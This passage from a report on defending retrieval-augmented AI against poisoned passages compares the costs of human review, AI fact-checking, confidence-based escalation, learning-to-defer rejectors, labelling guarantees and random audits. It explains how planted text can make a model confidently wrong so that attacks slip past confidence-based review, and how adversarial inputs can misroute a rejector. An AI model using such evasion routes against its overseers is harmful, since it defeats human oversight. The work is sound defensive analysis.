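| Review | $16.10 |
| Block | $4.90 |

Under the original assumptions, human review is better than doing nothing but worse than blocking, because a review costs $3 and still lets through 40% of attacks, while blocking a good answer costs only $5. Review becomes the best option once *F* exceeds about $18.

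A loss of $5 is probably too low for a system that blocks everything the filter flags, because such a system would refuse one question in 20 and users would start to leave. An attacker could also shut down good answers by making them look suspicious. Still, the calculation suggests reserving reviewers for cases where either mistake would be serious, such as a medical question where a wrong answer is dangerous and a refusal leaves the user without help. For low-stakes questions, the system could answer again without the flagged passage.

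### What human and AI checks cost

Three minutes per review is a reasonable guess for a short claim. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and could search the web. They completed 25.2 ratings per paid hour in the first round, or one every 2.4 minutes, and 13–15 in later rounds, or one every 4–4.6 minutes. At $3 for three minutes, or $60 an hour, one rating would cost between $2.40 and $4.60.

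Getting several opinions per case takes far more time and money. The first round averaged 5.5 ratings per sentence, which comes to 13 minutes and about $13. If every case in the example queue needed as many, the work would grow from 254 hours to about 1,100. A case with five passages and a doubtful premise would take even longer.

AI checks are much cheaper. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent fact-check thousands of misleading articles that language models had written. They estimated the average cost at 17.86 cents per article, about one-seventeenth of the $3 review. Based on the agent's activity and a price of 2.5 cents per search, running the model cost 6.40 cents and web searches cost 11.46 cents. For articles written with the PoisonedRAG method, the average total was 17.17 cents.

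Writing the articles cost even less, at 1.45 cents on average, so checking cost 12.4 times as much. For the two cheapest models that wrote them, checking cost 147 and 169 times as much. Anyone trying to overwhelm a review queue therefore has a large cost advantage, even over an operator who uses AI to check everything. Some of the articles also attributed invented claims to real institutions. The agent could not settle these without an expert or non-public data, so they would still go to a person.

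Checks that rely only on what a model learned in training are faster. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports times of about 0.02–0.06 seconds per claim on one graphics processor. Even at 0.06 seconds, a check is over 2,000 times faster than a person was in Jain and colleagues' first round. But these checks can't verify recent or private information.

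An AI check can also come between the filter and the reviewers. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation-checking tools, concludes that AI verification is useful only in narrow settings, because false alarms far outnumber real errors when errors are rare. Its two main examples of useful settings are queues that already contain many errors and systems in which people remove the false alarms afterwards. A review queue for poisoned answers could meet both conditions.

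If the operator ran an 18-cent AI check on each of the 5,075 flagged cases, and the check sent reviewers 90% of the poisoned cases and 20% of the clean ones, they would receive 1,071 cases and spend 54 hours on them. They would stop 43 attacks, five fewer than before, but block only 100 good answers. The net benefit would rise slightly, from $78,000 to $82,000.

That gain disappears if the AI check sends fewer than about 86% of the poisoned cases to a person, because each attack it dismisses costs far more than the reviews it saves. This standard is hard to meet for reasoning attacks, since even the best fact-checkers that Schlichtkrull describes misjudge more than a third of real-world claims. The AI check should therefore dismiss a case only when it has strong evidence that the answer is sound, and send everything else to a person.

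### Dividing the work by AI confidence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested whether people can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Raters with special training in fact-checking supplied the correct labels. The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking, searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgement, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with that verdict.

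| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with a majority of people for low-confidence cases | 89.3% |

People judged the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%. The improvement follows from these figures:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

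= (280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

That is about 30 more correct verdicts. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25.2 ratings an hour, the human review took about 61 hours, or two hours for each extra correct verdict. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues measured accuracy on the same sentences they used to choose the 0.62 cut-off.

The formula also implies that this division of work helps only under two conditions. First, the AI's confidence has to be reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Otherwise, the cases that reach people will not be the ones the AI gets wrong. Second, people's errors have to differ from the AI's. If people found the same sentences hard for the same reasons, they would do no better than the AI on them.

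Although the AI was well calibrated, many of its errors were in sentences it judged confidently. The published accuracy figures imply that it made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences that people didn't decide because the AI was confident. No one was trying to mislead the AI.

### Showing reviewers the AI's work

In a second round, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the low-confidence cases. They compared unassisted raters with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's work, with about 70 people in each group. The table shows three of the ten conditions. The last figure is calculated from the others.

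| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it whether it was right or wrong. Those who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made little difference. A "debate" in which the AI argued for both verdicts also made little difference, perhaps because it was so long that raters ignored it. Offering raters a bonus for accuracy did not make them less likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

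The benefit of showing quotations is less certain than the table suggests. It was the only one of nine comparisons to reach statistical significance (*p* = 0.023), and even if none of the nine kinds of help worked, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. In a later round with more ratings per sentence, majority votes by people who saw the quotations raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%, but many of those people had already practised the task. When Jain and colleagues later tested practised raters with and without the quotations, the quotations gave no significant benefit. The combined system reached 90.3% when raters had no assistance, and showing them the AI's verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate.

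These results support giving reviewers outside evidence without a verdict, at least while they are new to the task. Quotations used as evidence should not come from the collection under review, which may contain the planted text.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Sending cases to a person when the model's confidence is low could fail if a reasoning attack makes the model confident in a wrong answer. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a correct passage, either alone or with two passages that supported a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence was about the same in both cases, although they were wrong more often with the misleading passages. Their calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for another. Both were small open models with 8 billion parameters, and larger models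 may be less affected.

Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) found that GPT-4o and a small Llama model worded their wrong answers more assertively when more of the passages were false. The study used 100 questions, and Yigit-Sert judged confidence by hand from the tone of each answer. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, poisoned inputs reversed the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Answers with a stated confidence of 4 were right 10–17% of the time, while those with a confidence of 3 were right 58–84% of the time. On such inputs, a system that sent its least confident answers to people would send the ones more likely to be right.

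Unhelpful passages don't always have this effect. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), models given only unhelpful passages became less well calibrated, but their confidence spread out more rather than simply rising. This may be because those passages left the models unsure by giving no answer, whereas a planted passage supplies one.

Measuring confidence by agreement, as Jain and colleagues did, might not solve the problem. If the model reads the same planted argument all 50 times, it may reach the same false conclusion each time.

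Suppose the model is as confident in poisoned answers as in clean ones. If the operator of the example system sends the least confident 5% of answers to people, reviewers will receive 5,000 cases containing about five of the 100 attacks. They would stop three, saving $6,000, but the reviews alone would cost $15,000. If attacks raised the model's confidence, even fewer would reach reviewers. Kumar and colleagues suggest saving computation by running their ZKIP filter only on high-stakes or low-confidence queries. Choosing queries by stakes is sensible, but choosing them by low confidence could skip the attacks the filter is meant to catch.

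The model's confidence is still useful for finding ordinary mistakes. To find attacks, the operator should estimate *p* from evidence that doesn't depend on that confidence, such as the influence of a single passage, a mismatch between passage and question, or a conflict with an outside source.

### Learning to defer

The escalation rule uses one catch rate for every case, although reviewers are better at some cases than others. In learning to defer, a system learns from past cases who should decide each new one. It trains an extra model, called the rejector, to choose the decision-maker with the lowest expected cost:

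cost of decision-maker *j* = expected cost of *j*'s errors + *j*'s fee

If the only choices are to release the AI's answer or pay one reviewer, this reduces to the escalation rule. A learned rejector can pick up patterns nobody wrote down. For example, it might send doubtful dates to general reviewers and doubtful medical findings to specialists. But training it requires past cases with known answers, and examples of successful reasoning attacks are scarce.

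Adding a rejector also gives attackers a new target. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2025) tested a rejector that divided images between a model and three simulated experts. Small changes to the images reduced the system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. The changes did not affect the answers the model or experts would have given, so the whole drop came from sending images to the wrong decision-maker. When the attack steered images towards the weakest expert, accuracy fell to 13.4%.

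Montreuil and colleagues then trained a more robust rejector, which kept accuracy at 49.8% under the first attack and 64.8% under the second. Without an attack, its accuracy was 67.0%, lower than the original rejector's. Their mathematical guarantees cover only input changes up to a small, fixed size. A planted passage can add whole paragraphs to the input, so those guarantees don't apply to RAG. An operator who uses a rejector should test whether planted text can keep a case from reaching reviewers, as well as whether it can fool the reviewers.

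### Guarantees for selective labelling

Selective labelling accepts the AI's label for some cases and asks experts to label the rest. Some versions come with a guarantee about errors. The method of Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, works as follows:

1. The AI labels every case in a dataset and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample.
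3. For each possible cut-off, the method uses the sample to calculate an upper limit on the errors that would result from accepting all AI labels below it.
4. It chooses the highest cut-off that keeps this limit within a target ε, and experts label everything above it.

The share of wrong labels in the whole dataset is then at most ε, with probability at least 1 − α. Candès and colleagues set both ε and α to 5% in tests on text and images, and the method saved 14–60% of the expert labels. It saved 18% when the task was to decide whether a text contained misinformation. GPT-4o alone mislabelled 18.6% of those texts. Accepting every label with a stated uncertainty below 10% would have saved half the expert labels, but the error rate would have been 7.1%.

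This guarantee can hold even against an adversary, because it treats the dataset as fixed and relies only on the sample being chosen at random. Planted cases are as likely as any others to be sampled, however confident the AI is in its wrong answers about them. The guarantee does require the experts' labels to be correct, and it covers only the cases in the dataset when the sample is drawn, not questions that arrive later.

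The greater problem is that an average error rate is almost meaningless when attacks are rare. If 0.1% of cases are poisoned, an AI that labels everything "clean" has an error rate of 0.1% and would meet a 5% target without finding a single attack. To guarantee that at most ten of the 100 attacks in the example were mislabelled, the target ε would have to be 0.01%. By the rule of three, experts would then have to correctly label a simple random sample of about 30,000 cases before the method could accept a substantial share of the AI's labels.

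*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that limits errors among the accepted labels instead of across the whole dataset. It accepts a label if the model is unusually certain compared with its mistakes on a set of cases that people have already labelled. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 70B was wrong 18.2% of the time. With a target error rate of 10%, the method accepted 80.1% of the model's labels, of which 9.96% were wrong.

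The target applies to the expected error rate, and Huang, Liao and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, although their method tolerated moderate changes in tests. A new attack could violate this condition. If the AI had low confidence when it made its earlier mistakes and the attack makes it confidently wrong, the poisoned cases will look more trustworthy than any known mistake and the method will accept them. Drawing a new labelled set at random from current cases would help, but with a 10% error rate among accepted labels, the errors could still include every attack in the example.

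### How many random audits to run

To estimate how many attacks the filter has missed, someone has to audit a random sample of the answers it did not flag. If the auditors always recognise poisoned answers, they need to check about 3,000 and find none poisoned to be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the unflagged answers are poisoned (by the rule of three, 3 ÷ 0.001). If they find one poisoned answer, they need a sample of about 4,700 for the same confidence, and if they find two, about 6,300.

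Auditors miss some attacks, so a clean result is weaker evidence. If they catch a share *r* of attacks, the required number of cases to review is about 3 ÷ (0.001 × *r*).

| Auditors' catch rate | Audits needed if none finds poison | Hours at three minutes each | Cost at $3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 150 | $9,000 |
| 60% | 5,000 | 250 | $15,000 |
| 15% | 20,000 | 1,000 | $60,000 |

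With a 60% catch rate, the audit costs about as much as reviewing every case the filter flagged. If auditors also wrongly flag 10% of clean answers, 5,000 audits will produce about 500 false alarms, and someone has to resolve each one before the operator can say the audit found nothing. Hiring better auditors may therefore be cheaper than running more audits, especially for subtle attacks.

A limit of 0.1% also allows for a low catch rate. In the example, the filter leaves 94,925 answers unflagged, so up to 95 attacks could be missed within the limit. Since the filter catches 80 attacks, its true catch rate could be as low as 46%. It actually misses 20, or 0.02% of the unflagged answers. Even at that low rate, perfect auditors checking 3,000 answers would have a 47% chance of finding at least one attack, and would then have to continue checking.

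An operator can make audits more efficient by sampling expensive or suspicious questions more often. Candès and colleagues' method allows this if each error is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, an attack found in a case with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten. Every case must have some chance of selection, or attackers could hide among the cases that nobody samples.

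Audits don't have to delay answers, because auditors can check them after release. An operator could spread 3,000 audits over a year, at about 58 a week. But the result would be an average for the year, so a campaign that began in the last month could exceed the limit without the audits detecting it.
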